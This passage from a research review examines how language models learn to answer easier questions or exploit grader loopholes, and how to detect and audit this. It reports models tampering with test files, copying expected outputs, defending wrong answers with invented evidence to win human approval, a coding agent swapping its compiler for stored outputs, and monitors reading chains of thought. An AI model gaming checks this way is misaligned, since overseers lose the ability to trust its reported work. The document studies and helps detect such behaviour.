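They also trained a simple classifier to tell people from models by their whole sets of answers, which serves much the same purpose as Mahalanobis distance. The classifier separated every model from the human sample almost perfectly, but failed to separate people from a statistical generator that contained no language model. Unusual combinations of answers show that models differ from people, but they don't show which question the models answered.

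### Consistently answering the wrong question

A model that ignores every patient's kidney results and always names the usual drug would still pass most of these tests, because its answers are consistent. When the options change order, it picks the usual drug under its new letter. If that drug is B, it answers "yes" when asked whether B is the best choice and "no" when asked whether B is the wrong choice.

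Counting works better here if the tester knows how often the usual drug is right. If 10 of 100 patients need a different drug and the model names the usual one for all 100, it is wrong about those 10. The tester still can't tell from the count whether the model ignored the patients' histories or misjudged them.

Unstable answers can be equally hard to interpret, because even a careful model may be unsure. Li describes a paper on predators and prey that both developed a modelling approach and reported a result. The largest Llama gave 50% to "new finding", the experts' label, and 38% to "technical advance". Its reliability score was only 0.13, but its uncertainty seems reasonable. A change of wording may also change the meaning, and then a different answer is correct.

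Repeating a prompt shows how much of the instability is random. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that average answers differed by 0.05 points between two identical runs, but by 0.26 between the English and Lithuanian questionnaires. Most of the larger difference therefore came from the change of language, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model understood one version less well or used a shortcut in both.

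These patterns help a tester decide which answers to examine with altered versions or expert grading, but they can't prove that a model substituted an easier question. Li recommends sending experts the least reliable labels, along with a random sample of the reliable ones. The random sample matters most for finding substitution, because if a model consistently answers an easier question, its errors will be among its stable answers.

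## Measuring how much reasoning an answer needed

A model that always answers an easier question than the one it was asked can look perfectly consistent, but it may settle on its answers in less time than answering the actual question would take. Survey researchers look for similar behavior in people by timing their responses.

### Response times in surveys

*A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* (Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers decide how fast is too fast. They either estimate the least time a careful answer could take or inspect the distribution of response times. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (Bowling, Huang and DeSimone, 2025) gives a common rule of two seconds per item, so anyone who finishes a page of 20 items in under 40 seconds counts as speeding on that page. Timing each page catches people whom the total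 time would miss, such as a respondent who rushes through most of the survey but takes a break in the middle.

Other cut-offs use reading speed. In *Speeding in Web Surveys*, Zhang and Conrad (2014) allowed 300 milliseconds per word in a Dutch survey of 5,523 people. The average respondent was faster than that on 15 of 54 questions. Zhang and Conrad defined persistent speeders as those in the top quarter for speeding in both halves of the survey. Persistent speeders gave every item the same rating in an average of 1.9 of 8 grids of questions, compared with 1.0 for everyone else. Speeding therefore tends to go with another sign of low effort. It also has an advantage over the pattern indices, because it can reveal careless respondents whether they answer at random or repeat one answer.

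A fast answer can also come from an able respondent. In *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017) counted an answer as speeding if it took less than 350 milliseconds per word, or 3.5 seconds for a ten-word question. They cite a median reading speed of about 215 milliseconds per word for US college students. A student reading at that speed would finish the question in just over two seconds and, if it was easy, could answer it honestly before the cut-off. They acknowledge that they cannot easily tell a quick thinker, or someone with a ready answer, from a speeder. A slow answer may also come from a careless respondent who was distracted. Methodologists therefore recommend screening for very short times first and then checking the slower respondents for suspicious patterns.

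### Why length is a poor counterpart

The length of a model's chain of thought measures how much the model wrote, but the answer may have needed very little of that text. Length is still the obvious substitute for response time in seconds, which depends largely on the hardware and on how many tokens the model writes.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, had eight configurations of reasoning models answer competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions 25 times each. When they grouped the responses by length, the longer groups were usually less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.59. Difficulty probably explains part of this, because models write more on hard questions and get more of them wrong. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found that length mainly tracked puzzle difficulty and had almost no correlation (−0.05) with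 how efficiently the reasoning was structured.

Chen and colleagues propose measuring effort from the model's internal computation instead. A language model computes each token in a series of layers, and they measure the share of tokens for which the model's prediction settles only in the last 15% of layers. This share had an average correlation of +0.69 with accuracy. It may be a better measure of effort, but it requires access to the model's internals and does not show which question the model was answering.

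A model can also keep writing long after its answer is settled. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) interrupted two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, partway through their reasoning and made them choose an answer. On MMLU, where most questions test recall, these forced answers often matched the final answer from the beginning, well before a second model reading the text could tell what the final answer would be. On the harder questions of GPQA-Diamond, matches became more common gradually as the reasoning went on. Stopping the reasoning once a probe of the model's activations predicted the answer with high confidence cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

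The models could answer the easy questions without much written reasoning, even though none of the questions contained a planted shortcut. The largest model also reached its answers earliest.

Researchers can sometimes predict a model's decision from its activations before the model writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did this for decisions about whether to call an external tool. By altering the activations, they reversed the model's behaviour in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The written reasoning often justified the new choice instead of arguing against it.

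### TRACE

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measure how early in the reasoning a model could already have earned its reward. Their method is called TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, where AUC means the area under a curve. It assumes that exploiting a gap in the grader usually takes less reasoning than doing the task, and it has five steps:

1. Let the model write its full chain of thought and answer.
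2. Cut the chain of thought at several points, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
3. After each cut, add text that closes the reasoning and opens the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately. For mathematics, Wang and colleagues sampled five answers at each cut.
4. Score these answers with the training grader and average the rewards at each cut.
5. Plot the average reward against the percentage of reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve.

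Suppose the number printed before a mathematics problem happens to be its answer. One model copies that number and another works out the answer, but both write 800 words of plausible reasoning.

| Reasoning kept | Average reward, shortcut | Average reward, honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 25% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Each interval between cuts contributes its width, 0.25, times the average of the rewards at its two ends. The shortcut scores 0.25 × (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.975, and the honest solution, which is the same length, scores 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.325.

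Wang and colleagues use the model's average score before reinforcement learning as the threshold for deciding which scores are suspicious. The starting model earns its rewards mostly on easy problems. If the trained model needs even less of its reasoning on harder ones, it has probably found a shortcut. With a threshold of 0.4, TRACE would flag the first response in the example and pass the second.

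TRACE checks whether an early answer earns the reward instead of whether it matches the final answer. If a grader wrongly accepts every negative number, a model might answer −3 when its reasoning is cut off at one point and −20 when it is cut off at the next. Both answers earn the reward, even though they don't match.

### How well TRACE found planted shortcuts

Wang and colleagues planted four loopholes, each of which lets a model earn full reward by answering an easier question.

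| Task | Loophole | Easier question |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The right answer precedes the problem, like a problem number | Which number comes first? |
| Mathematics | The grader accepts any negative number | What is a negative number? |
| Programming | The prompt contains a solution and tells the model not to use it | What program is in the prompt? |
| Programming | The grader accepts any program containing "else" | What program contains "else"? |

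They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and a Llama model, with and without these loopholes. To find out which responses used the number or solution in the prompt, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. For the other two loopholes, they regraded the responses with a sound grader.

One problem, which has the number 0 printed before it, asks for the most carrots a horse can earn by moving around a chessboard. A trained model reasoned its way to 2 carrots, then abruptly concluded that the maximum was 0. When the same thing happens across many problems, cutting the reasoning short shows that the model could give the printed number from the start. Someone reading only this response might take the switch for a clumsy correction.

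Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger language model that reads the reasoning and judges whether it is genuine. They report F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are high only if a method finds most of the shortcuts and raises few false alarms. For a three-billion-parameter model trained with answers in its prompts, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 on mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor, and 0.6 on programming, compared with less than 0.1. When only a quarter to a half of the mathematics problems had a loophole, TRACE still scored above 0.8 once the model had learned to exploit the loophole, and the monitor scored lower.

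Reasoning length changed similarly whether or not training included a loophole, so it would not have distinguished the two groups.

The monitors were Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for programming, and current models might do better. A simpler test would also catch some of the shortcuts they missed. For example, with the grader that accepted negative numbers, one model calculated 115,200 and answered −115,200. A short program would catch this by comparing the answer with the last line of the reasoning.

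### Where TRACE fails

TRACE works by cutting a model's reasoning short, so it can't be used on a model that answers without any. The smallest model in the programming experiment learned to write "else" without a chain of thought, so Wang and colleagues had to exclude that model. Outside testers have a similar problem with commercial models whose reasoning they can't see.

Questions with only a few possible answers are also unsuitable. In the drug example, a model forced to answer before reasoning can name the usual drug and be right for nine patients in ten, so a model that later uses the kidney results will score about as high on those patients as one that ignores them. On the remaining patients, the shortcut gets no reward, so there is no rewarded response to flag. A tester could instead check whether the forced answer changes from the usual drug to the right one during the reasoning.

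Easy questions cause false alarms for the reason Boppana and colleagues found. Unnecessary checking also causes them. Suppose an honest model solves a problem in the first quarter of its reasoning and spends the rest verifying the result. Its average rewards at the five cuts might be 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives a score of 0.875. Training could make a model check more, raising all its scores. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the trained and starting models on problems known to have no loophole, but they did not test this.

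Finally, the threshold works only if the starting model rarely exploits loopholes. If it already copies answers from prompts, its average score will be high, and the trained model's score may not exceed that average. A set of problems without loopholes would help here too.

Training might also make a model capable enough to need less written reasoning without taking a shortcut. This did not happen in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the scores of models trained without a loophole stayed roughly the same or, under GRPO, fell. But those models were small, and Boppana and colleagues' results suggest that this is more likely in more capable models. For a strong current model, it is safer to compare scores on the same problems with and without the suspected shortcut.

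### Testing without a grader

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, compare forced answers with the model's own final answer, a method that can be used on tasks with no grader. They gave a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 50 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, once normally and once with the answer as a hint. They cut the reasoning every 30 tokens and recorded the first point at which at least four of five forced answers matched the final answer.

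The median was 73% of the way through the reasoning without the hint and 3% with it. For a randomly chosen pair of responses, one with the hint and one without, the measure would rank the hinted one as earlier about 88% of the time. This figure rose to 93% when both versions of a problem had correct answers, so the method was not just detecting errors.

However, the hint was still in the prompt when the model gave its forced answers, so an early match shows only that the answer was available. The model might still have worked the problem out in its full response. It also matched early on some easy problems without a hint. Shen and colleagues recommend using the measure to choose responses for closer inspection, and do not treat it as proof of a shortcut.

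### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, asked 16 models to reason step by step, then deleted one step (a sentence) at a time and had the model answer again. A step counts as necessary if deleting it changes the answer, and as sufficient if the model gives the same answer when given only the question and that step. The test costs one or two dollars per model and task and needs no access to the model's internals.

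The table shows some of the results for judging whether film reviews are positive and for GSM8K.

| Model | Reviews: necessary steps | Reviews: sufficient steps | Maths: necessary steps | Maths: sufficient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98% | 9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 91% | 5% | 89% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1% | 97% | 16% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 40% | 44% | 91% | 6% |
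| o4-mini | 88% | 2% | 88% | 2% |

When few steps of a model's reasoning are necessary, Basu and Chakraborty call the reasoning "scaffolding" if it improves accuracy and "decorative" if it barely improves it.

An unnecessary step does not show that the model took a shortcut, because good reasoning often repeats itself. A response about a patient might say that failing kidneys rule out drug B, and later that B would build up in the blood. If the tester deletes either sentence, the other still leads to drug C. The question is also still in the prompt, so the model can work out a missing step again.

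Basu and Chakraborty reply that redundancy cannot explain such low figures. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, at most 1/k of its steps should be necessary, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes for one film review, which is absurd. But their formula sets a maximum on k, not a minimum. With two complete routes, deleting one step never changes the answer, so no step is necessary.

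One of their own experiments supports the redundancy explanation, because Claude's steps were necessary much more often when the task left less room for redundancy. For reviews with a single clear cue, 3% of its steps were necessary, compared with 35% for reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story.

The high figures are doubtful too. Each probe that showed o4-mini a single step also included the whole review, yet the model recovered its original answer only 2% of the time, when random guessing would have matched it 50% of the time. Many of these probes may have returned no readable answer, which the calculation could have counted as a change. A similar fault had already appeared in the study's task of sorting news by topic, where a program misread Claude's answers. Correcting the program reduced the share of steps counted as necessary from 73% to 3.5%.

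Inaccurate models can also score high because almost any change to the text alters their answers. Nemotron-Ultra got only 26% of medical questions right, but 73% of its steps on them counted as necessary. Before interpreting a high score, a tester should run each prompt twice without deleting anything and count how often the answer changes.

To reduce the effect of redundancy, a tester can delete every sentence that uses a given fact. In the drug example, the tester would remove all mentions of the kidneys from the reasoning and the kidney results from the patient's history. If the model still picks C in a case where only the kidney results rule out B, it did not need those results to reach its answer.

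### When a shortcut takes work

GPT-5 mini took shortcuts more often on the train puzzles when Helff and colleagues increased its reasoning effort. Shortcuts should become rarer with more reasoning if they always save effort, so this result suggests that some don't. Training can still produce such shortcuts because it favours whatever earns reward, even if it takes more work.

A shortcut can be easy to use but hard to find. In the TRACE experiments, models found the loopholes during training and afterwards needed almost no reasoning to exploit them. A model that has to look for a shortcut while answering may write thousands of tokens first. If GPT-5 mini listed the eastbound trains only after failing to find a rule, answers forced early in its reasoning might have failed, and its TRACE score would then look like that of an honest solution. The coding agent that replaced its compiler with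 a table of stored outputs had also done a lot of work before doing so.

Using a shortcut can also require reasoning. Wang and colleagues disguised some of their hints as calculations, for example by writing 3×3+3 instead of 12. Models took longer in training to exploit hints that required more calculation, but all of them eventually earned nearly full reward. They also had to write out the calculation, which allowed the 72-billion-parameter monitor to spot it. Reading the reasoning therefore works best on some of the shortcuts that TRACE is most likely to miss.

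Low effort is a sign of only some substitutions. A tester who uses TRACE to choose responses for a stricter check should also include a random sample of low-scoring responses, especially on hard problems, where a model may switch to the easier question only after a long search.

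## Testing whether the training caused it

Finding question substitution in a trained model doesn't show what caused it. A narrow grader may have rewarded it during reinforcement learning, but inability to answer the original question, ambiguous wording or recall from pretraining could also explain it. The model could also have learned the shortcut before reinforcement learning, from the example responses developers usually use for fine-tuning.

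To tell these explanations apart, testers must compare models on questions whose right answers they already know. Moya and colleagues proved that testers cannot identify accepted errors from the training record alone.

### Four comparisons, from weakest to strongest

The weakest design compares unrelated models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models on eight kinds of task where they could score well by doing something nobody intended. Grok 4 did this most often and two Claude models least. But the models differ in size, pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the ranking which of these matters.

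Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning is a better test than comparing unrelated models, because both versions share the same pretraining. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this with four pairs of open models, including DeepSeek V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek trained from V3. The rate of unintended behaviour rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%.

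Greater ability may explain part of the increase. In one task, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty and the grader checks only the format. A model games the task if it invents the missing summary without mentioning that the file is empty. Some earlier models could not get far enough in tasks like this to game them.

A change during training may also be unrelated to any flaw in the grader. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models on programming tasks with planted loopholes, and trained controls in the same way with the loopholes closed. They then tested for wider misbehaviour, such as framing a colleague. One of the controls also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so anyone comparing the models only before and after training would have attributed to the loopholes some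 change that happened without them.

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Testing these checkpoints shows when the substitution began. If it is already common at the first checkpoint, reinforcement learning did not introduce it. If it appears later, as the lists of train names did in the experiment by Helff and colleagues, training is a likelier cause. But the model's ability also changes during training, so timing alone does not show that the grader caused the substitution.

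The strongest test is to train identical copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, but with different graders. The copies have the same pretraining and fine-tuning and take the same test, so recall, earlier habits and ambiguous wording cannot by themselves explain a difference between them. Researchers still need to check whether each copy can do the task, because training with one grader may teach it better than training with another.

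### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported an influential comparison involving reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward stands in for people's judgments. They trained models with seven billion parameters on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program.

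For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models that predicted human judgments, one trained on judgments from this task and one on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

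| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. The trained models had become better at answering a neighbouring question, namely what will convince someone with little time to check. On the reading task, they supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. Some of their wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, although the models had never seen those tests.

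Wen and colleagues also trained models from the same starting points with a reward for true correctness. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. People's approval of wrong answers increased much less than under the original rewards. Reinforcement learning could therefore make these models more correct, and the flawed reward is the best explanation for why the original training had not.

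The comparison is harder to interpret for the reading task. The reward for correctness depended only on the chosen answer, so nothing encouraged the model to write a good argument. Its arguments were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. Part of the difference in approval may therefore reflect worse explanations rather than more honest ones.

### A loose grader that made little difference

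Training against a narrow grader does not always increase accepted errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained identical copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks. The loose grader used the original tests, about three per task, and the stricter one used about 105 newer tests. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and trained five pairs of copies for 400 steps each.

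On new tasks, all scored with the stricter kind of test, the copies trained on the stricter tests did only 0.2 percentage points better than the other group (90% interval −0.4 to 0.7). Among the programs rewarded under the loose tests, the share that failed the stricter tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. About half of the programs that failed were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the newer tests.

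The models had mostly produced the same wrong programs before training. In nine of the 11 persistent groups of errors Zhang examined, the same wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted failures as among the trained models'. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth, although there was too little data for one of them to rule out a rise of a few points.

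These programs look like honest attempts. In the largest group, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one easy response. They fit the description of errors that a grader accepted better than that of question substitution. The result is strong evidence against the idea that a model will learn to exploit any gap in its grader, at least in small models and short runs.

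### Amplifying an earlier habit

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found much larger changes when earlier fine-tuning had introduced a shortcut. The task is a number puzzle, such as combining 3, 5 and 7 to make 22. The model writes its solution in one file, a second file tests it, and the model can edit both. It can earn the reward dishonestly by making the test always pass, which is tampering, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. Changing the target is closer to question substitution, because the model then solves an easier puzzle.

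When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. They then took models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. All the solutions had passed the test, but about 1.2% involved cheating. After the second round of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated on more than 96% of problems. Others, including Llama-3.1-8B, still rarely cheated.

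Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ran the same reinforcement learning again. Cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, so those examples, fewer than 200 in total, had caused the difference.

The share of fine-tuning examples that contained cheating also mattered. In three smaller models, each fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, cheating increased more slowly when that share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. In Qwen2.5-3B, the cheating rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at 45–52% with the larger shares.

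An earlier habit and a narrow grader can jointly cause cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated after the fine-tuning alone and did not learn to cheat from the reinforcement learning alone, but it did learn to cheat when it received both. Finding traces of a shortcut in the starting model therefore does not show that later training is harmless.

### Why the two results might differ

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest that the number of tasks on which a shortcut works may explain the disagreement. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some versions the wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others it was the same for many problems.

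Before training, wrong numbers made up about 13% of accepted answers. After training with GRPO, that share fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own accepted wrong number, and rose by 66 points when the same wrong number was accepted on every problem.

This happens because all the problems train the same weights. If a number is accepted on one problem, the model becomes more likely to give it on others, and if it is rejected, less likely. In a separate control, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, and how many problems shared the error no longer mattered.

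The two results fit the explanation because Zhang's wrong programs were specific to single tasks, while editing the test file works on every number puzzle. But Li and colleagues have not tested the explanation on those models. It would also predict that Zhang's accepted errors shrink, and most of them persisted. In the tiny model, a shared error was always the same number, but naming the usual drug gives a different answer for each condition. The experiment does not show whether training would act on those answers as one habit.

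### Tasks where the shortcut earns nothing

A shortcut matters more if it spreads beyond the tasks that rewarded it. To check for this, Khalifa and colleagues gave their trained models short programming problems from HumanEval, without further training, and let them see some of the tests. They then used a second model to flag cheating among the solutions that passed those tests, such as copying expected outputs into the program.

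The share of cheating solutions rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. The method of cheating also changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, had learned to rewrite the test on the number puzzles but now copied expected outputs, so more than a memorised edit carried over.

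Reducing the reward for cheating during training on the puzzles lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to as little as 15%, so the reward probably caused at least part of the spread of cheating from the puzzles to HumanEval. The exact rates are uncertain because the second model's classifications agreed only moderately to substantially with human ones.

There is also some evidence that reward exploitation spreads between less similar tasks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a model trained to exploit flawed rewards. Training it only on code raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing had rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised exploitation of coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

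Among the four pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, the average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. The difference may arise because a shortcut spreads less to tasks that are less like the training tasks. But developers had trained these models heavily on code, and outsiders do not know which exploits the graders rewarded, so the comparison cannot show whether a shortcut spread from other tasks or was trained directly.

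### A complete audit with invented numbers

Suppose a developer trains two identical copies of a medical model, one with a narrow grader that checks only the letter of the drug and the other with a strict grader that also checks that the reasons fit the patient. The tester then gives the starting model and both copies the same 400 altered patient histories, in which the usual drug is always wrong. The starting model names the usual drug in 24 cases (6%), the narrow-grader copy in 96 (24%), and the strict-grader copy in 28 (7%).

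Because every model answers the same histories, the tester should compare the answers item by item. Let b be the number of histories on which only the first model names the usual drug, and c the number on which only the second does. With n histories, the difference between the models and its rough 95% margin are:

difference = (b − c)/n

margin = ±1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

| Comparison | b | c | Difference and margin |
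|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow grader vs start | 78 | 6 | +18 ± 4 points |
| Strict grader vs start | 14 | 10 | +1 ± 2 points |
| Narrow grader vs strict grader | 76 | 8 | +17 ± 4 points |

McNemar's test is the right one for these paired answers, and it uses only the items on which two models differ. If the choice of grader made no difference, each of the 84 disagreements in the last row would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 76 to 8 would almost never happen by chance. The 14-to-10 split in the middle row is consistent with chance (two-sided p = 0.54).

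The narrow grader is therefore the best explanation for the increase, unless the copy trained with it became worse at medicine in general. To check, the tester gives both copies equally difficult control histories that don't steer a model towards the usual drug. If the copies get 81% and 83% of these right, lost ability cannot explain a 17-point gap.

These margins allow for chance in the choice of histories but not in the training. Another pair of copies might turn out differently, so the developer should repeat the whole experiment with new random seeds. Suppose the gap between the graders is 17 points in the first pair and 12, 22, 13 and 21 in four more. The average is then 17 points, with a margin of about 6. Zhang points out that with only five pairs, however large the differences are, an exact test based only on their direction cannot give a p-value below 0.031.

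### False alarms and combined detectors

Ordinary responses, unlike the altered histories, often don't have known answers, so a tester may use a detector, such as a model that reads the reasoning and flags suspected substitutions. Even a fairly accurate detector raises many false alarms when substitution is rare.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses contain a substitution. A detector that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others will flag 40 responses correctly and 95 incorrectly, so only about 30% of its flags will be correct.

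If a second detector has the same accuracy and its errors are independent of the first one's, both detectors would flag 32 of the 50 substitutions and about 9.5 of the 950 other responses. About 77% of the responses they both flag would then be substitutions, but requiring both to flag a response would miss 18 substitutions instead of 10.

Detectors probably don't make mistakes independently, because the same responses can be hard for all of them. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked two large models to tell sound programs from wrong ones that had passed the loose tests. Given one program of each kind from the small trained model, one judge would rank the sound program higher about 89% of the time and the other about 79%. On programs that the two large models had written themselves, every combination of judge and author scored only 59–64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Difficulty depended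 more on the programs than on the judge. Zhang did not measure how often the two judges made the same mistakes, but the result suggests some overlap.

Shared false alarms can remove much of the benefit of requiring both detectors to agree. If the second detector flags half of the first one's false alarms and 90% of its correct ones, both flag 36 substitutions and 47.5 other responses, so only 43% of their joint alarms are correct. A tester can measure the overlap by running both detectors on responses that experts have labelled.

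Alarm rates also need correcting before the tester compares models. The single detector flags 13.5% of responses, although only 5% contain a substitution. When its error rates are known, the tester can recover the true rate:

true rate = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (13.5 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10), or 5%. Training can change the error rates, so they have to come from labelled responses by the model under test. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the same people approved far more wrong answers after the model was trained than before.

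### Which conclusion each result justifies

| Result | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|
| Unrelated models substitute at different rates | The models differ, for unknown reasons |
| One model substitutes more after reinforcement learning | Something in that stage probably contributed |
| The rate is already high at the first checkpoint and stays flat | Training preserved an earlier habit |
| Copies trained with a narrow grader substitute more than copies trained with a strict one, over several pairs and with similar ability | The narrow grader caused the difference in this model on these tasks |
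| The increase disappears when the developer removes shortcuts from the fine-tuning examples | The earlier examples were a necessary part of the cause |
| The difference between the copies also appears on unrelated, unrewarded tasks | The effect of the grader spreads to those tasks |
| Two detectors flag the same response | An expert should check it |

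## Changing the grader

When an audit traces question substitution to a narrow grader, the trainer can change which answers the grader accepts. Survey designers rarely have this option, because most of their questions have no right answer to check. They can instead make questions easier or give respondents more reason to answer carefully.

Some changes to the grader cost little because a program can check the answers. A trainer can rename the objects in a problem and grade the new answers, add unanswerable problems, or change the reward for each kind of answer. Other requirements take judgment to check, such as whether the reasons given for a drug fit the patient. In roughly increasing order of cost, the trainer can use a better grading model, reward individual steps, or have experts check a sample of responses.

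### A stronger rubric grader

In a training rubric, each criterion, such as "recommends checking kidney function", has a weight, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

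A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same responses but had no influence on training. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed with it on 92% of each.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. The table shows the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

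| Questions | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after quality had started to fall. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

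Mahmoud and colleagues also had models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the specific one. The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria with several parts might remove many of these errors, but the researchers did not test this.

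They did find a way to tell, without consulting the panel, when to stop training. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable those answers become without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns what the rubric requires. In every run, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The method is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues that the training record cannot reveal accepted errors, because it also assumes that the model writes good answers when it can see the rubric. The panel's scores supported that assumption.

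When given the medical rubrics, the untrained model scored 0.75 out of 1 on them, more than any trained version scored without them. It is therefore worth checking whether the prompt states the missing requirement before replacing a grader.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A better grader cannot fix a rubric that omits part of the question. The panel of three judges preferred the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. Its answers were 2.8 times as long as the original model's.

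About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded a response for containing something, and only 9% depended on whether its claims were true or it avoided a fault. The model could therefore earn reward by answering a new, related question, "What might belong in an answer to this?" The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since nobody retrained the model with a more balanced rubric.

The judges' preference for the original model also depends partly on their instructions, which told them to mark down padding and pay special attention to false claims. HealthBench, on which the model trained with the strong grader improved, gives 76% of its weight to criteria about what a response contains. A developer has to decide whether the judges' preference or the HealthBench score is closer to what users want. The strong grader did less harm in both subjects, though each combination of grader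 and subject had only one training run. In the comparison without rubrics, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points with the strong grader and 2.26 with the weaker one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65.

### Rewarding steps as well as answers

One reward for a whole response treats its good and bad steps alike. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to examine the steps in about 1,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with a right answer, 18% of the steps were wrong but would have earned the same reward as the correct steps. In solutions with a wrong answer, 50% of the steps were correct.

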